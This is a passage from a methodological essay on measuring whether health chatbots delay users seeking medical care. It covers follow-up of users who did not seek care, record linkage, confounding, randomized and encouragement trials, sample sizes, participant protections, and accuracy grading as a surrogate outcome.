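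The true share is very unlikely to be near 40%, since that would mean every missing person needed an emergency department and didn't go. But accepting 93% means assuming that the missing people were like those who saw a doctor, and there is little reason to believe they were. There is also uncertainty from chance, as the 95% confidence interval for the 29 rated cases alone is 78% to 98%.

The same figures also give a range for possible harm. Among the 126 people who planned an emergency visit, between 2 and about 40 (1.6% to 32%) needed one and didn't go. The bounds don't show whether Ada's advice was the reason. If researchers had reached 30 of the 38 missing people by phone and found that all 30 had dropped the visit, 28 of them rightly, the range of 40% to 97% would have narrowed to between 82% and 94%.

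### Finding the missing people

Researchers can use linked regional or national records to follow everyone who received advice, including people who would never answer a survey. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) used hospital records and death registrations to follow 40,261 NHS 111 callers. The service had told 24,335 of them to care for themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, and 310 of those (1.3%) died or needed organ support within 30 days. In a companion study, *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage*, the figure was 3.5% among 2,000 emergency callers who received no emergency response.

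These figures include people who died at home, whom a study of hospital visits would miss. They don't show how many deaths the advice caused, because some callers may have been only mildly ill when they called and others might have died even with prompt care. The records also don't show who suffered at home for two weeks and then recovered. Among callers who died or needed organ support, those who had contacted the service three or more times had about four times the odds of having first received non-urgent advice. Chatbot evaluators could therefore start by checking users who keep returning with the same symptom.

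Records from a single provider are much weaker because they miss care that patients receive elsewhere. CUF requires a large deposit for hospital admissions, so many patients go to public hospitals instead, and Cotte and colleagues couldn't see those admissions.

Researchers can contact every user after a set time to learn about waits that never led to a visit, and the reasons for them, but getting replies is difficult. In Cotte and colleagues' email survey, only 192 of the 941 people without a recorded visit (about 20%) gave a usable answer, though the paper describes the response rate as high. Breda and colleagues sent a notification after two weeks to participants who had not yet seen a provider, but only 1,228 of the study's 13,917 participants (9%) eventually reported a clinician's diagnosis. The others may have recovered, seen a doctor who made no diagnosis, or ignored the question.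 Age, sex and type of illness hardly predicted who reported a diagnosis, but that doesn't rule out a difference between people who sought care and people who put it off.

Staying in closer contact with participants produces more detailed data, but from fewer people. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients keep diaries for four weeks about using chatbots while seeking care. But writing about a symptom, or being asked whether they have seen a doctor, may prompt people to see one. Researchers who contact people early could therefore shorten the delays in seeking care that they are trying to measure.

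Instead of sending one email to everyone, researchers can try hard to find a random sample of the missing people. This can change a result considerably. Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients*, studied 165,464 patients in Zambia, of whom 28,111 had stopped coming to their clinics. Health workers tried to trace 2,892 of these by phone, bicycle and motorcycle, making at least three attempts each, and established for 75% of them whether they were alive. After the researchers weighted these results to represent all the lost patients, estimated two-year mortality rose from 1.9% to 7.0%.

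Suppose 4,000 chatbot users have no recorded visit. Researchers email all of them and 800 reply, 20 of whom needed care. Alternatively, the researchers pick 400 at random and reach 320, 8 of whom needed care. Both methods give an estimate of 2.5%, or 100 of the 4,000, who needed care and didn't get it. But 3,200 people didn't reply to the email, so the true number could be anywhere from 20 to 3,220. With the random sample, the estimate ranges from 80 to 880, depending on how many of the 80 people not reached needed care. Even if those 80 are like the 320 who were reached, sampling error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40 to 200, so a real study would need a larger sample.

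The sample has to be random. *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up* acknowledges that staff in a Ugandan HIV program traced recently lost patients more often than others, which broke a central assumption of the correction. *Comparison of Methods to Correct Survival Estimates and Survival Regression Analysis*, a study from Malawi, recommends deciding in advance which group to sample from, because this requires fewer assumptions than adjusting the results later.

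Linked records and tracing work best together. Nyakato, Schomaker and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy*, compared them in different groups of young HIV patients in southern Africa. Of the lost patients whom tracers found, 13.4% had died, compared with 3.4% of those found through linked records. The groups differed, but the records also missed deaths outside health facilities. Linked records were better, though, at finding patients who had moved to another clinic. A chatbot study could search records for everyone first, then trace a random sample of those with no visit.

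### Privacy and consent

To link a chat to a medical record, someone has to work out which patient wrote it. Researchers have linked NHS 111 calls to medical records without asking each caller for permission. Lewis and colleagues had official approval to use records without consent, and Marincowitz and colleagues excluded people who had opted out. NHS Digital, which managed national health data, matched their callers to other records, and a code replaced each person's identity. A chatbot company could similarly send users' identifiers to a trusted health data organization, which would return visit dates with a code in place of each user's identity.

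Removing names isn't enough to anonymize a chat, because people also mention their jobs, towns and relatives. Researchers often need only the time of the chat, the symptoms and the triage level advised, so the company could share those without sharing the text. Breda and colleagues are releasing de-identified conversations only to qualified researchers and withholding raw data from wearable devices, partly because they could not fully anonymize some of it.

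In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA covers health providers and insurers but not what people tell a consumer chatbot, as a privacy lawyer explains in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Medical records also lose HIPAA protection when a user shares them with ChatGPT Health, according to EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026). OpenAI's terms then apply, and the company can change them. In January, Axios reported that OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the new health information. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in November, the company doesn't train its foundation models on synced records, but depending on the user's settings, it may use conversations that refer to those records to improve its models.

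For users who connect their medical records, OpenAI may already hold both the chat and the visits that followed. It could study delays in seeking care without linking another data source, although its health notice doesn't list outside research among the uses of this data. The notice allows disclosure to third parties that users choose, so independent researchers could ask users to share their data. But people who connect records have usually seen a doctor before, and may be quicker to see one again. According to IAPP's *The health AI agent rush*, dedicated health products store their chats separately from ordinary ones, so a study limited to these products would also miss symptom questions asked in ordinary chats.

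Asking for consent can remove the people a study needs. CUF invited 33,746 people to join ESSENCE, and the researchers learned what 721 of them (about 2%) did. Of the people who completed an assessment, 11,347 (70%) left without answering the second question about their plans. To reach it, they had to click through to see "next steps", which someone who felt reassured had little reason to do. Those who continued also had to share their report with a CUF doctor, which probably discouraged people who planned to manage at home.

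People who seek care aren't always more likely to consent to record linkage, so evaluators can't assume they know which way consent will bias their sample. Knies, Burton and Sala (2012), in *Consenting to health record linkage*, found that recent users of GP services were underrepresented among members of a British household survey who agreed to link their records. Agreement also ranged from 41% to 96% across the studies in *A systematic literature review of attitudes towards secondary use and sharing*.

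Where consent is necessary, researchers should ask for it before the user describes a symptom, perhaps when the user opens an account, so that the chatbot's answer can't influence who joins. The company could publish totals for users who declined, such as how many received advice to wait, so that readers can compare them with participants.

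## Estimating what users would have done without the AI

Knowing exactly when every user sought care isn't enough to tell whether the AI delayed any of them. An evaluator also needs a comparison group whose behavior shows what the users would have done without the AI. The two easiest comparisons are with people who don't use AI and with the users' own plans before they read the answer, but both can mislead.

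### Comparing users with non-users

*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compared active users and non-users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, among people with chronic health conditions. Over six months, 9.5% of the active users made two or more urgent care visits, compared with 23.3% of the non-users. Ash may have helped people stay well, or its answers may have discouraged visits they needed. It may also have had no effect, and the gap could exist because people who keep using such an app are healthier or better organized to begin with. The researchers adjusted for high blood pressure, but the groups could have differed in many other ways.

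A confounder is anything that affects both whether people use AI and how long they wait for care. Access to care is one. KFF found higher AI use for health information among uninsured adults, and Raynes and Maese report that 21% of recent users turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. People in either group may put off seeing a doctor whether or not they ask a chatbot.

The table gives a hypothetical example in which everyone needs care and the AI has no effect. In this example, 20% of people with easy access to a doctor delay care, compared with 50% of those without easy access.

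| Group | Can easily see a doctor | Can't easily see a doctor | Share who delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI users | 500 | 500 | 35% |
| 1,000 non-users | 800 | 200 | 26% |

An evaluator who compared the last column would blame the AI for a 9-point rise in delay that it didn't cause.

Worry can bias the comparison in the other direction. A woman frightened by a lump may ask a chatbot and then call her doctor the next morning, so users could appear to seek care sooner because they were more worried. Symptom severity can also bias the comparison, because people with crushing chest pain tend to call an ambulance without consulting anything, while people with a vague ache have time to ask a chatbot and would probably have waited longer anyway. Because these biases can point in opposite directions, we can't assume that the true effect is smaller than the observed one.

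Evaluators can adjust for confounders they have recorded, for example by comparing insured users only with insured non-users. But health records rarely include how worried someone was on a particular evening. *Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response in out-of-hours telephone consultations* describes a trial in which Denmark's 1813 medical helpline asked callers how worried they were and randomly varied whether call handlers received the answer. A chatbot could ask its users the same question, but it couldn't ask people who never open it.

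### Comparing users before and after

Comparing each user's plan before the answer with what they did afterward keeps differences between people from biasing the estimate, but symptoms also change on their own. People often look for advice when they feel worst, and many then start to feel better. Of 300 people who plan to go to the hospital before asking a chatbot about a headache, perhaps 180 go. If 110 of the other 120 would have stayed home anyway because their pain eased, at most ten of the 120 stayed home because of the chatbot.

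Changing symptoms can also hide harm. A man with appendicitis might plan to go to the hospital at noon, decide not to after reading a reassuring answer, then go at midnight because the pain is unbearable. His behavior matches his original plan, but he arrived 12 hours late. ESSENCE had no control group, so it can't separate Ada's influence from that of changing symptoms. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety*, which followed callers to a nurse triage line, recorded emergency visits within 4, 24 and 72 hours but presents them as a description of what callers did, not as effects of the service.

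### Randomly assigning people to AI, web search or usual care

Researchers can avoid confounding by randomly assigning people to use, for example, a chatbot, a search engine, or whatever they would normally use. If the groups are large, each will have about the same mix of worried, uninsured and mildly ill people, and the groups will also be similar in ways that nobody thought to measure.

Researchers should recruit participants while they are well, because few people will read a consent form while their chest hurts. *Interventions to Influence Consulting and Antibiotic Use for Acute Respiratory Tract Infections* reviews six studies that tried to reduce consultations. In three of them, parents who received advice booklets before their child fell ill consulted less often. In one, consultations fell by nearly 16% for sore throats and 13% for coughs. The *Internet Doctor* trial also enrolled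 people in advance, but only about 7% of the 43,769 people Little and colleagues invited took part, and they lived in less deprived areas than the rest. The trial allowed only one participant per household. This rule is sensible for AI studies too, because a wife who reads a chatbot's answer may also decide whether her husband seeks care.

Participants in both groups should describe any new symptom on the same short form before receiving advice. Otherwise, clinicians would judge who needed care using detailed chats for the AI group but much less information for the comparison group. The chatbot's users could then appear sicker just because it asked good questions.

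The main weakness of this design is that people don't stay in their groups. Someone assigned to web search can still open ChatGPT, and their search engine may show them an AI summary. This makes the groups more alike and hides part of any effect. Researchers shouldn't drop the people who didn't stick to their assigned group, because they may be the most worried, and dropping them would bring back the confounding. Comparing everyone by assigned group (an intention-to-treat analysis) is safer.

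No completed or registered trial appears to have randomly assigned people with new symptoms at home to use a chatbot or not, and then recorded when they sought care. A registered trial of lay people in China, listed by Veeva, compares a language model with a search engine, but its participants answer test questions about diagnosis and triage. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, February 2026) announced a trial with the American provider Included Health that would compare conversational AI with standard clinical practice. Google has since said the study is under way, but it takes place within virtual care, so it will probably miss people who read a reassuring answer and never contact a provider.

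### Randomly encouraging people to use AI

Instead of assigning people to use AI, researchers can leave everyone free to choose and encourage a random half to try it. If the encouraged group waits longer for care, the extra use of AI is the likely reason. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in use gives the effect on the people whom the encouragement persuaded:

effect of use = (delay rate if encouraged − delay rate if not) / (share using AI if encouraged − share using AI if not)

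Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used this method in the largest trial so far of a chatbot's effect on real health care. Over about a month in 2025, they randomized 12,498 online appointments at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. Right after booking, typically about a day before the visit, patients for half of these appointments received a link to a medical chatbot and a message encouraging them to use it. They used it before only 17.1% of those visits.

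Patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. Dividing by 0.171 gives a drop of 7 points among those who used it. An evaluator would look for this kind of change in behavior, but it's hard to interpret, because the first visit may have gone better or the chatbot may have made people feel that they didn't need a second one. Returns to other hospitals didn't count. The result was also only marginally significant, and it was no longer even marginally significant when the researchers allowed for similarities among patients of the same doctor or counted only each patient's first visit.

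Everyone in the trial had already booked an appointment, so it provides little evidence about whether chatbots stop people from seeking care in the first place. The 7 points also apply only to patients like those who accepted the offer. These patients were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, and an older patient with heart disease might react differently.

The calculation assumes that the encouragement affects care only by getting people to use the AI. A message that begins "Worried about a symptom?" could violate this assumption by reminding people to call their doctor, whether or not they open the chatbot. Dividing by a take-up of 17% multiplies any such error by almost six, so a reminder that changed visits by half a percentage point would look like a 3-point effect of the AI. Researchers can reduce this risk by sending the other half a message of the same length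 about the same symptoms, without mentioning the chatbot. In Sichuan, patients with and without the link kept their appointments about equally often, so the message doesn't seem to have worked as a reminder.

Encouragement works best where few people already use AI. Chen and colleagues chose a mostly rural population with little exposure to digital technology. In a city where most people already ask ChatGPT about their health, a message encouraging AI use might raise it by only a few percentage points.

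### Randomizing versions within a product

A company can randomly assign its chatbot's users to different versions, without having to recruit them from outside or persuade them to use it. Breda and colleagues did this with their Fitbit chatbot, assigning each participant to one of five versions. One let the user guide the conversation, and the other four, which asked questions first, gave more accurate diagnoses. They didn't compare how soon people sought care, but a company could do so with the same method, for example by adding a safety-netting sentence to half of its answers. ANZCTR's *Symptom checker self-care advice* (2025) describes a planned trial comparing ways of presenting a symptom checker's advice, including with generative AI.

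The comparison is fair only if the versions differ solely in the feature under study and the researchers keep everyone they randomized in the analysis. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomized 5,960 users of the Google Health app to a basic chatbot or to one of two versions designed to prepare patients for a doctor's visit. They analyzed only 802 after removing people who never started, conversations that weren't about health, and ineligible participants. New, acute problems made up 22.0% of the remaining conversations with the basic chatbot but 12.0% with the others, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The designed versions may have kept a different kind of user, or asked questions that changed how the software classified the visits. Either way, comparing how soon these two groups saw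 a doctor could mislead.

Only 95 people responded to the follow-up two weeks later. By then, 46 of the 73 respondents who had used a designed version (63%) had seen a clinician, as had 13 of the 22 who had used the basic one (59%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 19 percentage points lower with the designed versions to 27 points higher, which is too wide to show whether they led more or fewer people to see a clinician.

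Even a perfect comparison of two versions of a chatbot can't show the effect of having the chatbot at all. Suppose 25% of people who need care delay it after using version A and 23% after using version B, but only 20% would have delayed it without either. Version B is better than A, but both do harm. To estimate that effect, a company could include a group whose symptom questions get only a short standard notice about when to seek care. Some people in this group would ask another company's chatbot instead, as they would if the product didn't exist.

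### Introducing a service region by region

When a service starts in some regions before others, evaluators can compare how care-seeking changes in each. *Impact of telephone triage on emergency after hours GP Medicare usage* (Dunt, Wilson and colleagues, 2007) studied four Australian areas that introduced telephone triage. For three years, the researchers tracked monthly insurance claims for emergency after-hours GP call-outs in these areas and in a national sample from outside them. Claims fell significantly in three of the four areas.

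Crediting the telephone line with the fall in claims assumes that those areas would otherwise have followed the national trend. That is doubtful because the government chose areas with problems in after-hours care. An area often improves after an unusually bad year anyway, and other local changes, such as a new clinic, could also reduce claims. Randomly choosing which regions get the line first would remove the bias from selecting troubled areas and reduce the influence of other local changes, especially with many regions. Without such precautions, results can easily conflict, as *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage* found when it reviewed whether telephone triage reduces emergency visits.

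Regional data also dilute the effect. If one in ten people with urgent symptoms consults a new chatbot, and it causes an extra 5% of them to delay care, the share of all people with urgent symptoms in the region who delay rises by only half a percentage point, which a mild flu season could hide. Companies tend to launch chatbots across a whole country at once, which leaves no region without the chatbot for comparison.

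### Comparing people on either side of an advice threshold

Some systems calculate a risk score and change their advice at a cut-off. For example, a symptom checker might send people to the emergency department if their estimated risk is 5% or more. People at 4.9% and 5.1% are nearly identical, but they get different advice. If delays in seeking care jump at the cut-off, the advice is probably the cause. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

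*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026) explains the method using a study of 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for possible lung clots. Guidelines recommended a scan with contrast dye for patients above a certain result, and the study tested whether the scan damaged kidneys. Patients above the cut-off averaged about 60 years old and those below it about 50, so comparing all patients would have been misleading. Near the cut-off, the age difference was much smaller. Being above the cut-off had an estimated effect of −0.1 units on long-term kidney function (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.1). Doctors didn't always follow the guideline, so the researchers divided this effect by the change in the share of patients scanned to estimate the effect of the scan itself. The result was −0.4,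 with a much wider interval of −4.9 to 4.0. If some users ignored a chatbot's advice, the interval around its estimated effect would widen in the same way.

The method fails if people can choose their side of the cut-off. A symptom checker's user can change "severe" to "moderate" to get milder advice, whereas patients can't adjust a blood test. A pile-up of scores just below the cut-off would be a warning sign. Using each person's first score helps, because the first answer they get can influence whether they ask again. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, which studied an AI system that alerted hospital staff at a score of 65, used each patient's highest score instead. Treatment after an alert could have kept some of those scores from rising further, which may have changed who ended up just above the cut-off.

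A threshold comparison also estimates the effect of mild advice relative to urgent advice rather than to no AI, and only for people near the cut-off. If the system gave a man having a heart attack a 0.5% chance of one, he would be far from the cut-off, although cases like his most need study. The method also requires a score, which most chatbots don't publish. Where a score is available, researchers can use the extension in *Nonparametric Regression Discontinuity Designs with Survival Outcomes* (2026) to study outcomes such as time to first contact with a doctor.

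### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 20% of people who need urgent care would delay it without AI, and researchers want to detect a rise to 25%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size. The number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

These are all people who need urgent care. If they make up 2% of users, each group must contain about 54,500 users. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 20% to 22%, requires about 325,000 users per group.

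Encouragement designs need even larger samples. If encouragement raises use of the AI by 30 percentage points, a 5-point effect on users becomes a 1.5-point difference between the groups. Detecting that smaller difference takes (1/0.30)², or about 11, times as many participants, because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the difference. Low take-up is common even for simple materials. In *Childhood fever*, a survey of parents from a trial of an advice booklet, 109 of the 303 parents with access to the booklet had used it.

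| Trial | People needing urgent care, per group | All participants, per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses what they are assigned | 1,090 | 54,500 |
| Encouragement raises use by 30 points | about 12,100 | about 606,000 |
| Encouragement raises use by 17 points, as in Sichuan | about 37,300 | about 1.9 million |
| Everyone uses what they are assigned, and 20% need urgent care | 1,090 | 5,450 |

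Missing follow-up increases the required sample sizes further. If only 11% of participants reported back, about the share in Tan and colleagues' trial, the first design would need nearly 500,000 people per group. Recruiting more people wouldn't correct the bias from losing contact with those who stayed home.

A trial with 109,000 participants in two groups would be a huge undertaking for a university, but they would make up less than 0.05% of the 230 million people who, by OpenAI's count, discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's main difficulty would be following users afterward and working out which of them needed care. A comparison of versions within a product is therefore the most realistic large trial, preferably with a group that gets only the standard notice and with independent researchers in charge of the analysis.

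Researchers without access to a product can recruit people with defined warning symptoms, such as chest tightness on exertion or new breathlessness. The last row of the table shows the saving if 20% of participants need urgent care. But the result may not apply to vaguer symptoms. In the tests described earlier, ChatGPT Health recognized every textbook emergency but often underrated worsening asthma, so a trial limited to textbook symptoms could find little delay because it left out the harder cases. Asking people whether they have chest tightness may also alert them that it matters.

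Another option is to enroll only people who already use the chatbot for health questions. This raises take-up but leaves out new users, who may trust the chatbot more or less than existing users do. Recording how many hours people wait before seeking care, instead of only whether they delayed, can also reduce the number of participants needed without narrowing the population.

### Protecting participants

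Researchers may not give any group advice they know to be unsafe. They can show a false "strained muscle" answer to people imagining chest pain, but not to people who have it. Likewise, if tests show that the current version of a product wrongly tells people with worsening asthma to see a doctor within two days, the company should correct the advice for everyone rather than keep half its users on the old version for comparison. A trial is justified only where informed people disagree about which option is better, for example whether a chatbot or a web search leads to quicker care.

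Every group also needs a safeguard for emergencies, including the comparison group, since people can find dangerous reassurance through a web search too. A chatbot trial could screen everyone for warning symptoms such as chest pain before giving any other advice, and have a clinician call anyone who reports one.

The researchers have to decide before the trial starts what results would make them stop it. Otherwise they might explain away early signs of harm, or stop because of a chance difference. An independent committee should review the results at planned points, using a stricter standard of evidence at the early ones. If the committee instead used the usual 5% level at each of five equally spaced reviews, a system with no effect would appear to have one about 14% of the time.

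If the committee relied on statistics alone, it would stop a harmful trial too late. In the trial above, among the first quarter of the people who need urgent care, about 54 in the comparison group and 68 in the AI group would delay getting it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The committee also needs rules about single events. It could pause the trial if a participant dies after reading advice to wait, or if a reviewer finds a dangerous answer, even if the user ignored it. Little and colleagues did no interim analysis, which may have been acceptable for coughs and colds but wouldn't be for chest pain.

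### How safeguards can hide the effect

A good safeguard prevents the delays that the trial is meant to measure. Suppose an emergency screen catches 60% of the people who need urgent care in both groups, and everyone it catches goes promptly. Delays fall from 20% to 8% in the comparison group and from 25% to 10% in the AI group. The difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2, and a trial with 1,090 people needing urgent care in each group has only about a 37% chance of detecting it. Researchers might then report that the AI is safe, even though users of the ordinary product, which has no such screen, would still be delaying care.

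Human supervision has the same effect. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, a Google research chatbot, with patients at a primary care clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one for a preset safety reason, but they corrected or added to as many as six of them. The study doesn't show what those patients would have done without the corrections.

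Less visible safeguards can matter too. Tan and colleagues told their basic chatbot not to give medical advice or diagnoses, and excluded people who were pregnant or had known mental health disorders. Breda and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the chatbot was for research and did not provide medical care, which may have made them less willing to rely on it. These precautions are reasonable, but they make the studies less like ordinary use.

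Researchers shouldn't weaken the safeguards to get a clearer result. They can save the AI's answer before anyone corrects it, have clinicians grade it, and report how often the safeguard was triggered in each group. If 40 people in the AI group triggered it and 10 in the search group did, that would be a warning even if equal numbers delayed care. Researchers can also screen people before randomizing them and calculate the sample size from those who remain. The result would then apply to people the screen doesn't exclude, and a company could rely on it only if its product included the same screen.

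## Can behavioral outcomes replace accuracy grading?

Behavioral outcomes cannot replace accuracy grading, because some dangerous answers cause no delay in seeking care that researchers can detect. Grading is not enough on its own either, since fewer wrong answers do not always lead to fewer delays. Evaluators can grade a new chatbot's answers within days, while a trial of how soon its users seek care may need tens of thousands of people.

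### From under-triage to delay

Among people who need care,

P(delay) = u·a + (1 − u)·b

Here u is the under-triage rate, a is the chance that someone delays after reading advice to wait, and b is the chance that someone delays after reading advice to go. Suppose a is 0.8, b is 0.3, and 40% of these people would delay without the chatbot. If the chatbot under-triages half of them, 55% delay, 15 percentage points more than without it. If it under-triages 10%, 35% delay, 5 points fewer than without it.

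With c as the share who would delay without the AI, the break-even point is

u = (c − b) / (a − b) = (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2

The AI therefore does net harm only if it under-triages more than 20% of the people who need care. Even at 20%, where the net effect is zero, it would still discourage some people from seeking care while prompting others to seek it sooner.

Accuracy grading measures u, but a, b and c matter just as much and can only be estimated from data on behavior. If users were more skeptical and only half of those who read advice to wait delayed, the break-even point would rise from 20% to 50%. If only 30% of people would delay without the AI, any under-triage would do net harm. Nobody knows the values for a chatbot. The study of NHS 111 calls found no further service use for 34% of callers told to go to an emergency department, which suggests that 0.3 is a plausible value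 for b. There is less evidence for a, because it depends on the people who stay home.

Over-triage affects the formula only through b. A chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department never under-triages anyone, so u is zero and 30% of the people who need care delay. But if users learn to ignore it and b rises to 0.45, more people delay than would without the chatbot.

The values of a and b can also change when a model improves. Chatbots may be most likely to under-triage vague symptoms, and people with vague symptoms may wait regardless of what they read. If a new version gives these people the right advice and they still wait, u falls but delay doesn't. An evaluator therefore can't assume that values of a and b measured in users of the old version will hold for the new one.

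### What graders miss

Graders don't see which symptoms a user forgot to type, which warnings they skipped or which advice they didn't believe. In ESSENCE, the Portuguese study of the symptom checker Ada, doctors judged Ada's advice on urgency to be the most appropriate in 296 of 385 non-emergency cases (77.0%). Yet only about 35% of participants with ratings had an appropriate plan right after reading it. Someone who graded only the advice would have greatly overestimated how appropriate users' plans were.

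Cotte and colleagues looked for predictors of appropriate care in 479 cases. People with an appropriate plan after reading Ada's report had almost three times the odds of receiving appropriate care (odds ratio 2.84, 95% confidence interval 1.55 to 5.34). The appropriateness of Ada's advice was not a statistically significant predictor.

The analysis can't show that accuracy hardly matters. It adjusted for people's plans after they had read the advice, and changing those plans is the main way the advice could affect what they did, so the adjustment could hide an effect of the advice. Without the adjustment, the level of care Ada advised was clearly associated with what people did. That association doesn't prove an effect either, since sicker people probably received more urgent advice and would have sought more urgent care anyway.

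### What behavior misses

Bad advice can end well by luck. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to rest and his wife drives him to the hospital anyway, a study of behavior would record prompt care, even though the same advice could delay care for a user who lives alone.

An average across conditions can also hide a serious fault in how the product handles one of them. Even a trial large enough to detect a 5-point rise in delay across all urgent conditions could miss a large rise among people with asthma if few participants had asthma. A grader can write a hundred asthma cases and find the problem before anyone uses the product.

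Behavior also depends on which services are open. CUF, the hospital network in ESSENCE, offers no in-person primary care from early Saturday afternoon through Sunday, which leaves video consultations and the emergency department. Doctors judged 74.7% of weekday emergency visits appropriate, but 57.5% of weekend ones. Cotte and colleagues suggest the closures may partly explain the difference. If results from the same app can differ between weekdays and weekends, they may not carry over to a country where people wait weeks for a GP or pay for each visit themselves.

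Studies of behavior are slow, too. The ESSENCE paper appeared in March 2026, more than two years after the first participants enrolled. Developers may replace a chatbot several times in that period. By contrast, the researchers who graded ChatGPT Health started two days after its launch and published the following month.

Even a timely study of behavior may not show what to fix. Users might wait longer to seek care because the advice was wrong, because the right advice came at the end of a long reply, or because the local clinic had closed. A developer who knows only that delays have increased can't tell whether to retrain the model or shorten its answers.

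### Accuracy as a surrogate outcome

Medical researchers often use a quick measure in place of a slow one, such as blood pressure in place of heart disease. They call the quick measure a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition, under which a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome.

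To meet this definition, the surrogate has to predict the true outcome. It also has to capture the treatment's whole effect, so that once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment someone received tells us nothing more about their outcome. In simplified notation, with Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome,

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

It is much easier to show that under-triage predicts delay than to show that it fully captures a chatbot's effect on delay. Users told to wait probably wait longer than users told to seek care, so under-triage should predict delay. But this doesn't establish that a chatbot that under-triages less than another also causes less delay.

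For chatbots, the treatment is the AI system, the surrogate is whether its answer under-triages, and the true outcome is delay. Full capture then requires a and b to be the same for every system compared. The table gives a hypothetical example in which they aren't.

| System | Under-triage (u) | Delay after advice to wait (a) | Delay after advice to go (b) | Share who delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
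| C | 10% | 80% | 45% | 48.5% |
| D | 20% | 60% | 25% | 32.0% |

System C might put its advice below a long list of possible causes, while system D puts the advice first and asks the user to check the symptom again in two hours. A grader who counted only under-triage would choose C, even though far more of C's users delay care.

Prentice also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Under-triage may be a fair surrogate when two versions of a chatbot differ only in medical knowledge and word their answers alike. It is much weaker for comparing a chatbot with Ada, whose reports look different. It can't be used to compare using a chatbot with using no AI, because without AI there is no advice to grade.

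Another of Prentice's examples suggests how to improve the grading. Researchers wanted to evaluate breast screening by counting advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. Their definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that women without an advanced cancer rarely died of breast cancer, and strict enough that screened and unscreened women with advanced cancers had the same risk of dying.

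Under-triage is a similarly rough category, since it combines "stay home" with "see a doctor tomorrow" for someone who needs an ambulance. Two chatbots could have the same under-triage rate but different values of a if one makes mostly small errors. If graders also recorded how far off the advice was and how prominently it appeared, the remaining differences between systems would probably shrink, and accuracy would become a better surrogate.

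### Lessons from medical tests

Doctors have faced the same problem with scans and blood tests. In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, Fryback and Thornbury (1991) arranged the evidence for a scan in six levels: image quality, diagnostic accuracy, effect on the doctor's thinking, effect on the treatment plan, effect on the patient's health, and costs and benefits to society. They argued that success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the levels above it. On this scale, grading a chatbot's advice belongs at the second level, and asking users about their plans belongs at the third or fourth. Care-seeking behavior comes just before the fifth, because a person can see a doctor sooner without becoming healthier.

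Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, caution against using accuracy as a surrogate for patients' health. In one trial they describe, PET scans identified people whose lung cancer had spread too far for surgery to help, but the scans didn't reduce the number of patients who had their chests opened, because surgeons still wanted to confirm the result in the usual way. In another trial, a faster test for the cause of chest infections didn't speed up treatment, because doctors preferred to wait for the slower results.

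Better accuracy does sometimes help patients. When doctors used a fluorescent technique to look for bladder cancer, they found and treated more tumors at the first diagnosis, and the cancer came back less often. Accurate chatbot advice is less certain to help, because the person acting on it is usually not a doctor and may be frightened, short of money or alone.

Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues also argue that a test can improve health without being more accurate, for example by giving results sooner. This conflicts with Fryback and Thornbury's claim that each level is necessary for the next, at least if that claim means that every improvement in health requires an improvement in accuracy. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues seem right, and their point applies to chatbots too. A developer could reduce delay by moving the advice to the first line of a chatbot's answer, without changing the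 advice.

Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, call randomized trials the gold standard but say that researchers rarely use them to assess diagnostic tests. Ferrante di Ruffano, Davenport and colleagues (2012), in *A capture-recapture analysis*, also found few trials of how tests affect patient outcomes. One reason is that such trials often need samples several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments do.

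The lung cancer trial is a good model for chatbot studies because the researchers recorded the decisions that followed each scan, so they could trace the failure to the surgeons' strong preference for operating. Without those records, readers might have blamed the scanner. A chatbot trial should likewise record what advice each person received, what they understood and what they planned to do, as well as when they reached care.

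### Do more accurate AI systems cause less delay?

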